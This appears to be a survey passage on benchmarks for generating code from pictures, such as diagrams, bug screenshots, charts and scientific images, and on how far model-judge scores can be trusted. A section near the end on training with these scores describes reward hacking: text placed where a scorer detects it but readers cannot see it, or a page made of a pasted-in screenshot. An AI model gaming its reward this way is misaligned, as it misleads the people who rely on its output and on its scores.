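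Two strong text-only models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, solved none of the problems without the diagrams. As with HumanEval-V, this confirms that the diagrams are needed to solve the problems, but not that they are hard to understand.

GPT-4o did best, with a pass@1 of 49.7%, followed by a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 48.7% and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro with 44.3%. GPT-4o solved 60% of the problems in Python and 40% in C# and Scala. Chai and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble in languages with strict rules about types and which parts of a program can use a variable. However, GPT-4o solved one sorting problem in C# but not in Python.

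All the models did poorly on design patterns, which are standard ways of arranging classes for a common purpose. Other mistakes were more basic. GPT-4o left out a function in a Java program, and an InternVL model used different function and attribute names from those in the diagram.

Training helped here too. M2-Coder, a 7B model that Chai and colleagues trained on 13.1 million examples, scored 25.3%, compared with 12.0% for the standard Qwen2-VL-7B. Using only the first stage of training, mostly on pictures of code, gave 10.0%, and using only the second, on 168,000 problems with diagrams, gave 18.0%, so the model benefited from both.

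### Hand-drawn diagrams and diagram markup

Developers often sketch diagrams by hand. *CAS2UML* (Scholz and Sadeghi, 2026) provides 557 hand-drawn UML diagrams: 271 class diagrams and 286 activity diagrams, which show workflows much as flowcharts do. They were drawn on tablets, plain paper and checkered paper, so they vary far more than Visustin's charts. But most are copies of diagrams that had already been checked, many of which were drafted with the help of a language model, so they have the irregular lines of a real sketch without the gaps and ambiguities of a first draft. Each drawing comes with code in PlantUML, another text notation for diagrams, rather than a program, so the dataset can test whether a model reads a sketch correctly but not whether it can implement it.

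A common approach is to convert the diagram to text before writing the program. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several systems that do this. One, UML2Dep, adds decision tables to a diagram of the messages between parts of a program, then identifies which data each step depends on. With this method, more of the generated programs compile and pass their tests. Another, EdgeFlow, gives the model an extra picture showing only the outlines, which helps it identify boxes and arrows more accurately without further training.

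The scores above are for models from 2024 and early 2025. *OmniDiagram*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), has results for some newer ones, but on the easier task of turning a diagram into Mermaid, PlantUML or LaTeX markup. On its own benchmark, 82.4% of the markup from Gemini 3 Flash rendered, and the model's visual score was 73.6 out of 100. GPT-5 mini reached 77.6% and 62.8. The paper's own 7B model scored higher than both, at 94.3% and 75.5, after training that used questions generated by another model about each rendered diagram. A visual score might miss a single reversed arrow, which a program's tests could reveal.

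### From a figure in a research paper to code

Machine learning papers usually include a figure of the model's architecture, with boxes for the layers and arrows for the data passing between them. Researchers draw these figures to explain their work, so the task of turning them into code avoids one objection to Flow2Code, which is that its flowcharts were converted from finished code.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list one benchmark for this task. It accompanies MDCAgent, a 2025 system in which one agent identifies the parts of the figure, another writes the code and a third checks it. The survey also mentions a study in which models turned whiteboard sketches of machine-learning workflows into Python notebooks and a language model judged the results.

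An architecture figure rarely specifies a model completely. It may show a box labelled "attention" that is repeated six times, but the layer size is often in a table and the training settings in an appendix. *AutoP2C* (2025) therefore gives its multi-agent system the whole paper, including the text and figures, and aims to generate a complete code repository that reproduces the paper's results. This is much harder than passing a few unit tests, and failures are harder to trace because the cause could be a misread figure, a setting missing from the paper or an ordinary bug.

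Running the code is also a weaker check here than for a flowchart. The program crashes if a model connects two layers of incompatible sizes, but if the model puts two layers of the same size in the wrong order, the program runs and the network may even train normally, though it doesn't match the figure.

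## SWE-bench Multimodal: fixing bugs reported with screenshots

A picture can also show what is wrong with an existing program. Someone who notices a misplaced label on a map may post a screenshot on GitHub with a sentence or two of explanation, and a developer has to find the cause. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) contains 619 such tasks from 17 JavaScript projects (the abstract gives 617). As in SWE-bench, the model gets the issue and the whole codebase and has to produce a patch.

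### From 135,000 pull requests to 619 tasks

Yang and colleagues searched GitHub for popular JavaScript projects and picked 17 with visual output. They include Carbon (IBM's library of interface components), OpenLayers (interactive maps), bpmn-js (business process diagrams) and Prism (syntax highlighting for code). Of the projects' 135,000 pull requests, 1,478 resolved an issue and had a working link to an image or video in the issue or the tests.

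The researchers spent about ten hours per project on installation, but could run the tests for only 679 of these candidates. They removed 36 whose test results changed from one run to the next, and 24 that they judged impossible after reading them. They set aside 102 of the remaining tasks, from five projects, for developing systems. The other 517 tasks, from 12 projects, form the test set. A typical test task has a codebase of 549,000 lines, and the human-written fix changes 27 lines in two files.

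A patch succeeds if it passes the unit tests, as in SWE-bench. In 69 tasks, from OpenLayers and the charting library Chart.js, the tests also render the output and compare it pixel by pixel with stored screenshots. This can reveal a misplaced label that a check of return values would miss.

### What the pictures show

The issues contain 862 images. Almost half (401) are screenshots of webpages, 194 show code, 107 are diagrams and 54 show error messages. The rest are mostly artwork, maps and charts. Seventy tasks include a video, often of something a still image can't show, such as an element that jumps when the user drags it. Many Carbon issues include pictures of both the actual and the expected result.

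In 62 tasks, the issue contains no image. These tasks qualified because of a video or because the tests contain an image, which the model doesn't see.

For the other 557 tasks, the researchers judged whether a developer could solve the issue from the text alone, then looked at the image and judged again. They considered the image necessary in 83.5% of the tasks. They also found that 80% of the images contained information that plain text could not convey, such as colour or spacing.

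One of the images they considered necessary comes from a Prism issue. The user had written an HTML tag with this attribute:

```html
data='[["Month", "Days"], ["Jan", 31]]'
```

The single quotes mark where the attribute's value begins and ends. Prism coloured the double quotes inside the value grey, as if they were punctuation too. The issue's text includes the code and a complaint that quotes inside HTML attributes are highlighted as punctuation. The screenshot shows which quotes are affected and their colour. A fix has to make Prism treat only the outer quotes as punctuation.

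This example suggests that 83.5% is too high. A programmer, or an agent that can run Prism, could paste the attribute into it and see the grey quotes without the screenshot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced maintainer might reproduce the bug or guess what it was, but they still counted the image as necessary. They were stricter about an issue from the publishing tool Quarto, where the image was only a sample file for the code that triggered the bug.

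### Results in 2024

The table shows the share of the 517 test tasks that each system resolved.

| System | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with a browser and screenshots | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| SWE-agent with JavaScript error checks | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent with its original tools | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Agentless, adapted to JavaScript | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| File retrieval | 6.0% | 5.0% |

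SWE-agent lets the model search, edit and run the code in any order. Agentless follows a fixed sequence, first finding the place to edit and then writing the repair. The retrieval system selects files by matching words, and the model writes a patch from those files. At the time, the best systems resolved 43% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to tools designed for Python. Agentless finds code with a Python parser, a program that breaks source code into functions and classes. With a standard JavaScript parser instead, it solved none of the development tasks, so the researchers spent 15 hours writing another one. Even with the new parser, Agentless missed a faulty component called Tab in one project because the code defined Tab in a style that is common in JavaScript but not in Python. The model then wrote a new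 Tab, although GPT-4o identified the faulty one when given the code directly. The researchers left out two other leading systems, AutoCodeRover and Moatless, because adapting them would have meant rebuilding them.

This explains Agentless's poor results better than it explains SWE-agent's, since SWE-agent has few tools specific to Python and still solved only 12.2% of the tasks.

The average also hides large differences between projects. With the browser tools, GPT-4o resolved 63 tasks in total, and 41 of those were from OpenLayers, where it resolved 51.9% of the 79 tasks. On the other 11 projects, it resolved only 5%. It solved none of the 38 Prism tasks, including the one about quotes. OpenLayers had only about 50 images, so at least a third of its tasks had no image. That may be one reason for the high score, but the tests may also be easier to pass.

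Access to a browser had mixed effects. On the development tasks, GPT-4o took screenshots in 38% of its attempts, averaging 7.5 in each of those. Nearly three times as many attempts hit the cost limit as without these tools. Excluding attempts cut off by the limit, 19.6% of GPT-4o's patches were correct, compared with 10.4% when it had neither the browser nor the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with the browser than without it.

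### The same issues without their images

Yang and colleagues also ran two of the systems on the development tasks with the images removed. SWE-agent's score fell from 11% to 8% with GPT-4o and from 16% to 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The retrieval system fell from 10.0% to 8.0% with GPT-4o and from 14.1% to 11.2% with Claude.

These differences amount to only two or three tasks in a hundred, although the researchers describe the role of the images as critical. With a shorter input, the retrieval system using Claude scored slightly higher without images (9.4%) than with them (7.8%). All the systems kept at least 70% of their score without images, whereas models given HumanEval-V without its diagrams solved nothing.

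The loss was larger on tasks where the researchers had judged the image necessary, with SWE-agent with Claude falling from 17.6% to 8.8%. On tasks where they had judged it unnecessary, removing the image doubled the score from 11.1% to 22.2%. An irrelevant image might distract a model, but with so few tasks the increase could easily be due to chance, and the fall could be too.

These models solved only the easiest issues, perhaps the ones with the clearest text. A stronger model might depend more on the images, because it would get close enough to fixing harder issues that missing a visual detail could make it fail.

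### Scores in 2026

The next table shows results from Anthropic's system cards, with the month the company reported each one. Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages.

| Model | Reported | Multimodal | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 27.1% | 80.8% | 77.8% | 53.4% |
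| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 59.0% | 93.9% | 87.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 54.9% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 80.3% |

The 59.0% and the 12.2% from 2024 aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks. According to the appendix to Anthropic's April card, the company tests its models on the public development tasks. The best published result on those in 2024 was about 16%, in the comparison with and without images. The development set contains no tasks from OpenLayers, which had supplied most of GPT-4o's successes.

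Anthropic removed one development task because it didn't work in the company's test environment. That leaves 101 tasks, so each counts for about one percentage point. Mythos Preview's five runs ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, or from 57 to 62 solved tasks.

According to the appendix, Anthropic also stopped counting ten tests of existing behaviour, from four tasks in a PDF library, because they sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to the repair. It stored copies of all the images and put them directly into the issue text so that the model would still receive them if a link broke. For three projects, it changed the format of the test results to make them easier for a program to read, but left the tests unchanged. None of these changes addresses tests that reliably reject a correct repair.

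Mythos 5 scored about four points lower than Mythos Preview, although it did better on the other three benchmarks. Judging by the spread of Mythos Preview's runs, random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap this large between two five-run averages. But Anthropic's June card refers to a different document for the test set-up, the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, so the conditions may have changed. Also, with only 101 tasks, choosing a different set of similar ones could easily move a score by five points. The drop is therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 is worse at this kind of work.

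Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 keeps Multimodal in its SWE-bench section but drops Verified. All three models in the table now have successors, so these scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Why the scores are so far below those on Verified

Mythos 5 scores 41 points lower on Multimodal than on Verified. The programming language probably explains little of this gap. On Multilingual, Mythos 5 scores only 3 points lower than on Verified, and Mythos Preview scores 7 points lower. An average over nine languages could hide one weak language, but JavaScript alone is unlikely to account for a 40-point drop. Variation between runs can't explain the gap, since Mythos Preview's best and worst runs were only 5 points apart.

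Memorisation could widen the gap by raising scores on Verified, whose Python repairs are all public. Anthropic found signs of memorisation there, but excluding the suspicious problems left Mythos Preview's pass rate roughly the same. Anthropic did not report this check for Multimodal, whose repairs are also public.

The tasks themselves are harder. Yang and colleagues estimated that 44% of a sample of Multimodal tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with 9% on Verified. The human repair changes only one file in 40% of Multimodal tasks, compared with 83% in the original SWE-bench. SWE-bench Pro is therefore a fairer comparison than Verified, because its repairs also tend to span several files, but the gap is still 25 points.

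Some of that gap could come from tests that reject valid repairs. Yang and colleagues removed tasks that looked impossible, but the remaining tests may not accept every correct solution. If an issue asks for a way to hide a chart's legend, a model might add a working setting called "hideLegend". The patch would still fail if the maintainers chose "showLegend" and the test uses that name. A pixel comparison could likewise reject a label that is readable and well placed but not where the maintainers put it.

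The development tasks may be especially prone to this, because many of them ask for something new. Their issues have 45 labels for feature requests and 52 for bugs, whereas the test set's issues have 79 and 267. A bug report usually implies the correct behaviour, but a feature request leaves more choices to the developer. Still, Mythos Preview solved 62 of the 101 tasks in its best run, so the tests can make at most 39 unsolvable. That is about half of the roughly 74 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed, so faulty tests can't be the only reason for its low score.

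Anthropic reports only overall scores, but a breakdown by project would help explain the shortfall. In 2024, SWE-agent with GPT-4o and a browser solved none of the 37 development tasks from wp-calypso, the code behind WordPress.com's interface. If the newest models also fail on most of these tasks, this one project could account for much of the shortfall.

The importance of the images is the hardest to judge. Removing them lowered scores only slightly in 2024, but a much stronger model may depend on them to a different degree, and Anthropic's cards don't include a run without them. Mythos 5's high score on chart questions isn't enough evidence either, because fixing these bugs may require noticing that a button is a few pixels too low and tracing the fault to a style rule. The available scores therefore can't separate the effect of the images from the effects of harder tasks and faulty tests.

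To help explain why Mythos 5 fails some tasks, researchers could add a careful written description of each picture, without hints about the repair, and run the model on those tasks again. If it then succeeded much more often, difficulty reading the pictures would be a large part of the problem. Engineers could also inspect the rejected patches and count how many fix the reported fault.

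## Omni-I2C and Vision2Code: many kinds of picture, and how far the scoring can be trusted

A unit test can show whether a repaired program works, but most pictures have no such test. Design2Code instead matches blocks of text on webpages, and ChartMimic traces what plotting code draws, but neither method would work for a scanned letter or a photograph. Two benchmarks from 2026, Omni-I2C and Vision2Code, cover many kinds of picture and rely heavily on model judges. Both papers also report tests of their judges, which are some of the best evidence on how far to trust such scores.

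### Omni-I2C: altered originals in five languages

*Omni-I2C* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) contains 1,080 pictures of 45 types, including circuits, maps, equations and diagrams of cells, each paired with the code that draws it. The code is in Python for 357 pictures, LaTeX (a typesetting language that scientists also use for diagrams) for 265, SVG (which describes a drawing as shapes with coordinates) for 192, HTML for 166 and SMILES (which writes a molecule as a line of characters) for 100.

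Much of the material comes from public galleries, including the matplotlib gallery that made Plot2Code so exposed to contamination. The researchers therefore altered the material. A language model rewrote the style of each program, such as its fonts and layout. Annotators then changed colours, label positions and wording by hand, and gave some pictures false or meaningless labels. If a diagram of a cell labels the nucleus "harbour", for example, a model has to read the word, because general knowledge would give the wrong answer.

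This defence suits picture tasks better than a search for overlapping text in the training data. It also takes less work than having programmers write every item from scratch, as HumanEval-V did. But it leaves each program's structure mostly intact, so a model that has memorised the gallery's code for a shaded curve only has to change the colours and the text. The altered items are now public too, so they may be in the training data of models trained since March. Testing models on both the original and the altered pictures would show how much memorisation helps.

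### Checking the code against two lists

Omni-I2C gives each generated program three scores. For the first, GPT-4.1 compares the original picture with the one the program draws and grades composition, text, individual elements and style. The other two are based on the code. For each reference program, a language model lists the functional units (steps such as a loop that draws the bars) and the key parameters (such as constants, coordinates and labels), and people check the lists. A model judge then looks for each entry in the generated code. A partial unit counts as half, so a program with 4 complete units and 1 partial one out of 6, for example, scores 75% for functions. If it also matches 9 of 20 parameters, it scores 45% for parameters.

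The judge is more consistent when it works from a fixed list. Over ten runs on the same programs, the variance of the parameter score was 82% lower than when the judge compared the two programs directly, but for functions the reduction was only 11%.

SMILES needs a different scoring method because one molecule can have several correct spellings, such as CCO and OCC for ethanol. The scoring program converts each string into a molecule and records which small groups of atoms it contains. It then divides the number of groups the two molecules share by the number of distinct groups in the two combined. If the reference has 20 groups, the answer has 18 and they share 15, the score is 15/23, or 0.65. Benzene and cyclohexane have SMILES strings that differ only in capitalization, but they score 0 because their rings have different kinds of bonds.

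The table shows the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, with a plain prompt.

| Language | Programs that ran | Image score | Functions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98.2% | 80.4 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| Python | 95.0% | 80.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 |
| SVG | 99.5% | 70.2 | 67.4 | 42.4 |
| LaTeX | 69.4% | 52.6 | 41.0 | 26.4 |

On SMILES, 96% of its answers were valid and the average similarity was 82%. Of the 13 models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest execution rate (97.2%), Gemini 3 Pro did best on the two code lists, and GPT-5.1 did best in Python. Zhou and colleagues set the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 to minimal reasoning effort, so these models could probably have done better.

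Parameter scores are lower than function scores in every language in the table. Zhou and colleagues see this as a gap between logic and precision, and part of it surely is. In one Python example, two models misjudged the frequency of a wave, an error that is easy to miss by eye. But the scoring widens the gap, because a partly correct function earns half a point while a slightly wrong parameter earns nothing. When Gemini 3 Pro redrew a map in SVG, it got 92 for the image and 100 for functions but only 32 for parameters, because its colours, marker sizes and coordinates didn't exactly match the original. Not every model follows the pattern, since InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, scored slightly higher on parameters than on functions in both HTML and LaTeX.

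The function list has a related weakness, a milder form of the problem with comparing programs by their text. In a LaTeX example, two models lost points because they filled a region with basic drawing commands, while the reference used a specialised plotting package. In an HTML example, a model lost points for leaving out a safety check that the picture could not have shown.

LaTeX is the hardest language on all the measures in the table, largely because so many programs don't compile. Assuming failed programs were scored as zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro's LaTeX pictures that did compile averaged about 76, compared with 85 for its Python pictures, a gap of 9 points instead of 28. When Qwen3-VL-235B was asked to describe the picture before writing code, the share of its LaTeX programs that compiled rose from 72% to 90% and its image score from 46 to 61. Its function score rose by less than a point,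 apparently because the code judge gives credit for the right steps even if the program doesn't run.

### Vision2Code: rubrics with caps

Most pictures have no published code, so a benchmark that needs reference code has to leave them out. *Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, May 2026) needs only the picture. The researchers took 600 images from 15 existing datasets and kept 539, rejecting those that were blank, illegible or otherwise impossible to reconstruct. The benchmark has 136 charts, 116 scientific images (molecules, circuits and physics problems), 99 geometry figures, 81 graphs of nodes and edges, 68 documents and 39 computer-generated 3D scenes. The model has to redraw every image, including scanned letters, in Python with matplotlib.

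A judge model, Qwen3.5-122B, compares the rendered image with the original using a rubric written for that dataset. It grades each of the rubric's four categories from 0 to 5, and the score is the weighted average of these grades. The score is capped if something essential is wrong.

Take the bar chart that would get at least 90 out of 100 on ChartMimic even though most of its bars have the wrong height. Vision2Code's chart rubrics give numeric information 30% of the weight, structure 30%, text 25% and cleanliness 15%. If the judge gives 1 for the numbers and 5 for everything else, the average is

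0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 5 = 3.8.

But numeric information is one of the two critical categories, and a grade of 1.5 or less in either caps the score at 2.5, so the chart gets half marks. Other caps depend on the dataset. For example, a circuit with the wrong connections can't score more than 2.5, and neither can a physics diagram with a force pointing the wrong way.

The overall score in the table gives each dataset equal weight. Programs that fail get zero.

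| Model | Programs that ran | Overall | Bar charts | Molecules | Documents | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6% | 4.12 | 4.84 | 3.83 | 4.08 | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 98.9% | 4.10 | 4.70 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 2.43 |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 90.9% | 3.29 | 4.57 | 3.02 | 2.92 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.2% | 3.17 | 4.71 | 0.73 | 2.14 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 81.6% | 3.00 | 4.49 | 1.59 | 2.07 | 0.27 |
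| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9% | 2.41 | 3.51 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.1% | 1.60 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

Models whose programs run more often don't always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a higher execution rate than Kimi K2.5 but a lower score. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-397B's programs crashed more often, but its overall score rose because the pictures it produced scored roughly 3.7, up from 2.7. Crashes matter most for Qwen3.5-9B, but even the programs that ran averaged only about 2.1.

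The models do well on charts and much worse on 3D scenes, where the best score is 2.43. They often get the objects' depth and relative positions wrong. Some of these errors may come from matplotlib, a plotting library that sometimes draws overlapping solids in the wrong order. The rubric is also strict here, since a scene with all the right objects but no depth can't score more than 2.5. Oddly, GPT-5.4 scores well below its smaller version, but with only 39 scenes, a few failures have a large effect.

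Elsewhere, models made errors that changed what the picture meant. They reversed arrows in graphs, left out double bonds in molecules and drew circuits with gaps. One model turned a table in a document into a plot.

Vision2Code also helps explain why LaTeX is so hard. Omni-I2C tests each language on different pictures, so a low LaTeX score could be due to the language or to the diagrams. Periasami and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini reproduce 292 documents in both Python and LaTeX. The Python programs ran in 84.9% of cases and scored 3.35, while the LaTeX programs ran in 65.8% and scored 1.52, so the language alone can make a large difference. Many of these documents were scanned forms with irregular layouts, which probably suit LaTeX badly, so the difference may be smaller for the diagrams in Omni-I2C.

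### Which scores agree with people

To test Vision2Code's scoring, Periasami and colleagues had four people rate 180 reconstructions from six models on a scale from 0 to 5. The average of the four ratings was reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). In Omni-I2C's test, ten people ranked three models' reconstructions of 100 pictures. The table compares the automatic scores with these human judgements. The Vision2Code column gives ordinary correlations and the Omni-I2C column gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

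| Score | Vision2Code | Omni-I2C |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| LPIPS | not tested | 0.27 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DreamSim | 0.69 | not tested |
| Judge with general instructions | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| Judge with the benchmark's own rubric | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.83 |

SSIM is almost useless for this purpose because it compares brightness and contrast in small windows at the same position in both images. If a model draws a correct graph but places the nodes slightly differently, every window with a line in it matches poorly. LPIPS and DreamSim compare images with neural networks instead of pixel by pixel, and DreamSim was trained partly on human judgements of similarity. CLIP similarity does better than SSIM, but its correlation of 0.44 means that it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings, whereas a correlation of 0.84 accounts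 for about 70%.

The largest gain therefore comes from using a judge at all. Vision2Code's rubrics raise a judge's correlation by only 0.04 to 0.05 compared with general instructions. The improvement appeared with both judges, but with 180 pictures it could partly be chance. The exact weights hardly matter, since the main judge's correlation fell by only 0.001 when Periasami and colleagues weighted all four categories equally. Removing the caps lowered it by 0.02.

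These correlations probably overstate how well a judge can separate two good models. Both tests included weak models whose pictures are easy to tell from those of the best models, and a wide range of quality raises a correlation. Human ratings are also imperfect. Annotators paid little attention to wording in the Design2Code study, and someone rating a chart from 0 to 5 may also miss a wrong value. A judge could agree with people partly because it overlooks the same things.

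Zhou and colleagues also used 16 annotators to measure how well the judge agreed with people on each aspect. Agreement was highest on composition (0.78) and style (0.74), lower on text (0.69) and lowest on whether the elements were right (0.65). The weaker agreement on elements matters because missing or misread elements, together with layout errors, made up more than 60% of the faults the researchers found when they examined models' outputs by hand.

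### Two judges and 71 planted errors

Periasami and colleagues had a second judge, Kimi K2.6, grade every reconstruction. It gave lower scores than Qwen3.5-122B but ranked all nine models in the same order, and the two judges' scores for individual pictures correlated at 0.94. Kimi K2.6 did not seem to favour the Kimi K2.5 models. When the judges graded the same pictures again, their scores changed by an average of only 0.09 points for Qwen and 0.16 for Kimi.

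The two judges agreed much more closely than Design2Code's judges did, perhaps because both used the same detailed rubrics. Omni-I2C's code scores are less certain. Three judges ranked programs from three models, and their rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.63. It is also unclear which judge produced the final code scores, since the paper names Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one place and GPT-5.3 Codex in another. If it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, that model graded its own programs as well as those of other models.

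Stable scores can still be wrong, because two judges may miss the same fault. To test for this, Periasami and colleagues took 71 reconstructions that both judges had scored at least 4.5 and edited the code to add one error to each, such as a missing bar or a changed chemical bond. They checked whether the judges lowered their scores.

| Judge | Lowered the affected category | Average drop in that category | Lowered the final score |
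|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65 of 71 | 2.36 | 66 of 71 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68 of 71 | 2.02 | 71 of 71 |

Both judges did worst on geometry. The errors they missed included a shortened side of a trapezoid, a broken connection in a parallelogram and a missing right-angle label. Qwen also missed a bar removed from a chart, a changed bond in a molecule and a gap in a circuit, and Kimi missed a changed number on the edge of a graph. Several of these errors would make the picture wrong for any practical purpose.

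The test favoured the judges in two ways. First, each picture was otherwise nearly perfect, so there were few other flaws to distract from the planted error. A judge may be more likely to overlook a missing bond in a drawing that also has overlapping labels and a crooked ring. Second, the researchers chose pictures with very high scores, which tend to fall a little on a second grading even if nothing has changed. An average drop of two points is far too large to come from this effect, but a small drop doesn't prove that the judge saw the error.

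Judges can also detect the same error but differ on how serious it is. For one error planted in a chart's numbers, Qwen lowered the numeric grade from 5 to 4, while Kimi lowered it to 2.5. If the other grades stayed at 5, the weighted averages would be 4.7 and 4.25. The caps would have little effect here, since they mostly depend on the judge giving a low grade.

### VCode: asking questions about the drawing

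A judge's grade doesn't show what information a reconstruction has lost. *VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures this more directly. A model receives an image, which may be an ordinary photograph, and writes SVG code to redraw it. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then answers a question about the original image using only the drawing. For a photograph of a bedroom, the question might be whether the lamp is on a side table or a nightstand. The benchmark has 464 image-question pairs, taken from three existing sets of visual questions.

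GPT-4o-mini scored 61.7% with the original images, 46.8% with GPT-5's drawings, which were the best in the comparison, and 41.7% with Claude Opus 4's drawings. Lin and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4 tools that locate objects, trace their outlines and read text, and let it compare its drawing with the original and revise it. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score with Claude Opus 4's drawings to 54.0%.

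This method has an advantage over visual similarity because it tests whether an image keeps the information needed to answer a question. If a photograph shows three sheep in a field and the question is how many there are, a rough sketch of three sheep would pass even though it looks little like the photograph, while a beautiful drawing of two sheep would fail.

However, a correct answer doesn't always depend on the drawing. On the 146 questions from university subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 50.0% with the original images and between 39% and 45% with the drawings of nearly all the leading models. It still scored 43.8% with drawings from OmniSVG, a specialised model whose drawings were among the least similar to the originals. Many of these questions are multiple choice, and GPT-4o-mini can probably answer some of them from general knowledge or by guessing. On 60 questions about depth and distance,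 GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with GPT-5's drawings than with the original photographs (66.7% against 63.3%), a difference of two questions. A control with blank images would show how much of the 46.8% was due to GPT-5's drawings.

The score also depends on who answers the questions. People scored 50.4% with the original images and 40.6% with the drawings, so much of their difficulty was with the questions themselves. CharTide avoided part of this problem by first checking that the second model could answer the questions from the original chart. Its ten questions per chart also cover more of a picture than one or two would, but details that no question mentions can still be wrong.

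### Training a model on the scores

Researchers also use these scores to select training data or as a reward, so scoring mistakes can end up in the model. Periasami and colleagues used the scores cautiously to select training data. A model redraws an image by writing code, then tries to redraw its own drawing. Each training example pairs the first drawing with the code that produced it. The researchers kept only cases in which the first drawing scored at least 4 and the second scored lower, which suggests that the model could draw the picture but not reliably read it.

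Training on 1,271 such examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on Vision2Code from 1.60 to 1.86. The same method raised the score of Phi-4 Multimodal, an open model from Microsoft, from 0.58 to 0.74 with only 110 examples. Because Qwen3.5-122B had both selected the examples and graded the results, the researchers repeated the grading with two other judges. Most of the improvement remained, with a gain of 0.21 instead of 0.27 for Qwen3.5-9B and a gain at least as large as before for Phi-4.

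Some of the improvement from training doesn't depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-9B reached 1.72 when it trained on examples that hadn't been selected by score, and 1.70 when it trained on examples that had scored below 4. A likely reason is that the code in every training pair produces the picture it is paired with. If the judge overrates a poor copy of a circuit, the model still learns the correct code for that copy. The judge's mistakes would do more harm if each program were paired with the original image instead. Selection mattered much more for Phi-4, whose score fell to 0.41 when it trained on unselected examples.

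Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the score. The model writes several programs for the same instruction, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, whatever earned them the points. For PrismaCoder, Sun and colleagues therefore replaced the single overall grade with a rubric that Gemini 3 Pro writes for each instruction. Some of the checks apply to every task of that type and others only to this one. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, applies them, partly to the code and partly to the rendered picture. The reward is

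S = λ_c × S_code + λ_v × S_visual,

where S_code and S_visual are weighted averages of the checks and the two λ weights add up to 1. A program that fails to render gets zero.

The code for the webpage with its footer across the middle passed all five code checks, but the picture scored only 0.18. With equal weights, the reward would be 0.59, which seems high for a visibly broken page. But the training compares each program with the other attempts at the same instruction, so the broken page would still count as a bad example if most of the others put the footer in the right place and scored 0.9.

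Sun and colleagues tested the rubrics as a filter by training Qwen3.5-9B on two equal-sized sets of examples from the same pool. A judge had chosen one set by overall grade and the other by rubric. The rubric set gave better results on every benchmark, by as much as 24 points for charts written in the language Vega-Lite but by less than a point on Design2Code, which tests copying webpages.

The complete PrismaCoder training also raised scores that don't involve a judge, including ChartMimic's low-level score. This is the best evidence that the models did not simply learn to score well with a judge. On a test of turning pictures of molecules into SMILES, Qwen3.5-9B's similarity score rose from 67 to 96, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92. These gains are the combined effect of ordinary training on examples and reinforcement learning. In separate tests with two other base models, reinforcement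 learning further improved all twelve measures.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call reward hacking the central obstacle to this kind of training. Reward hacking means a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. With a visual score, it might copy the background and large shapes of a page but neglect the small text, or place text where the scoring program detects it but a reader can't see it. But there are few well-documented examples of models doing this with a visual score, so it is hard to say how common it is.

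There is clearer evidence that training for a visual score can make a model narrow. MSRL-7B's programs failed more often on Plot2Code after reinforcement learning on charts. VinciCoder-8B, also trained using reinforcement learning with a visual reward, was the best open model at redrawing images in SVG in tests by Sun and colleagues. But it scored only 1.7 at editing webpages, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size. Both models may have become worse at whatever the training left out, without exploiting a flaw in their scores. VinciCoder's earlier training on examples may also have contributed as much as the reward.

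ReLook, one of the systems in the survey, gives no reward for code that doesn't render and accepts a revision only if it improves the score. These safeguards don't correct a score that is wrong. A page containing only the pasted-in screenshot would still get full marks for appearance. To reject such a page, the reward must also depend on what the code contains, such as real text and working buttons.

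## The same task given as text and as a picture

Claude Mythos 5 scores 41 points lower on SWE-bench Multimodal than on SWE-bench Verified, but the two sets contain different bugs, so the gap doesn't measure how much the pictures lower its score. To measure that, researchers have to keep the task fixed and change only its form. The HumanEval-V experiment with written descriptions nearly did this, but the descriptions also explained the rule that the model had to discover. Turning the text of a problem into an image is stricter, because both versions then contain the same words.

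### HumanEval as an image

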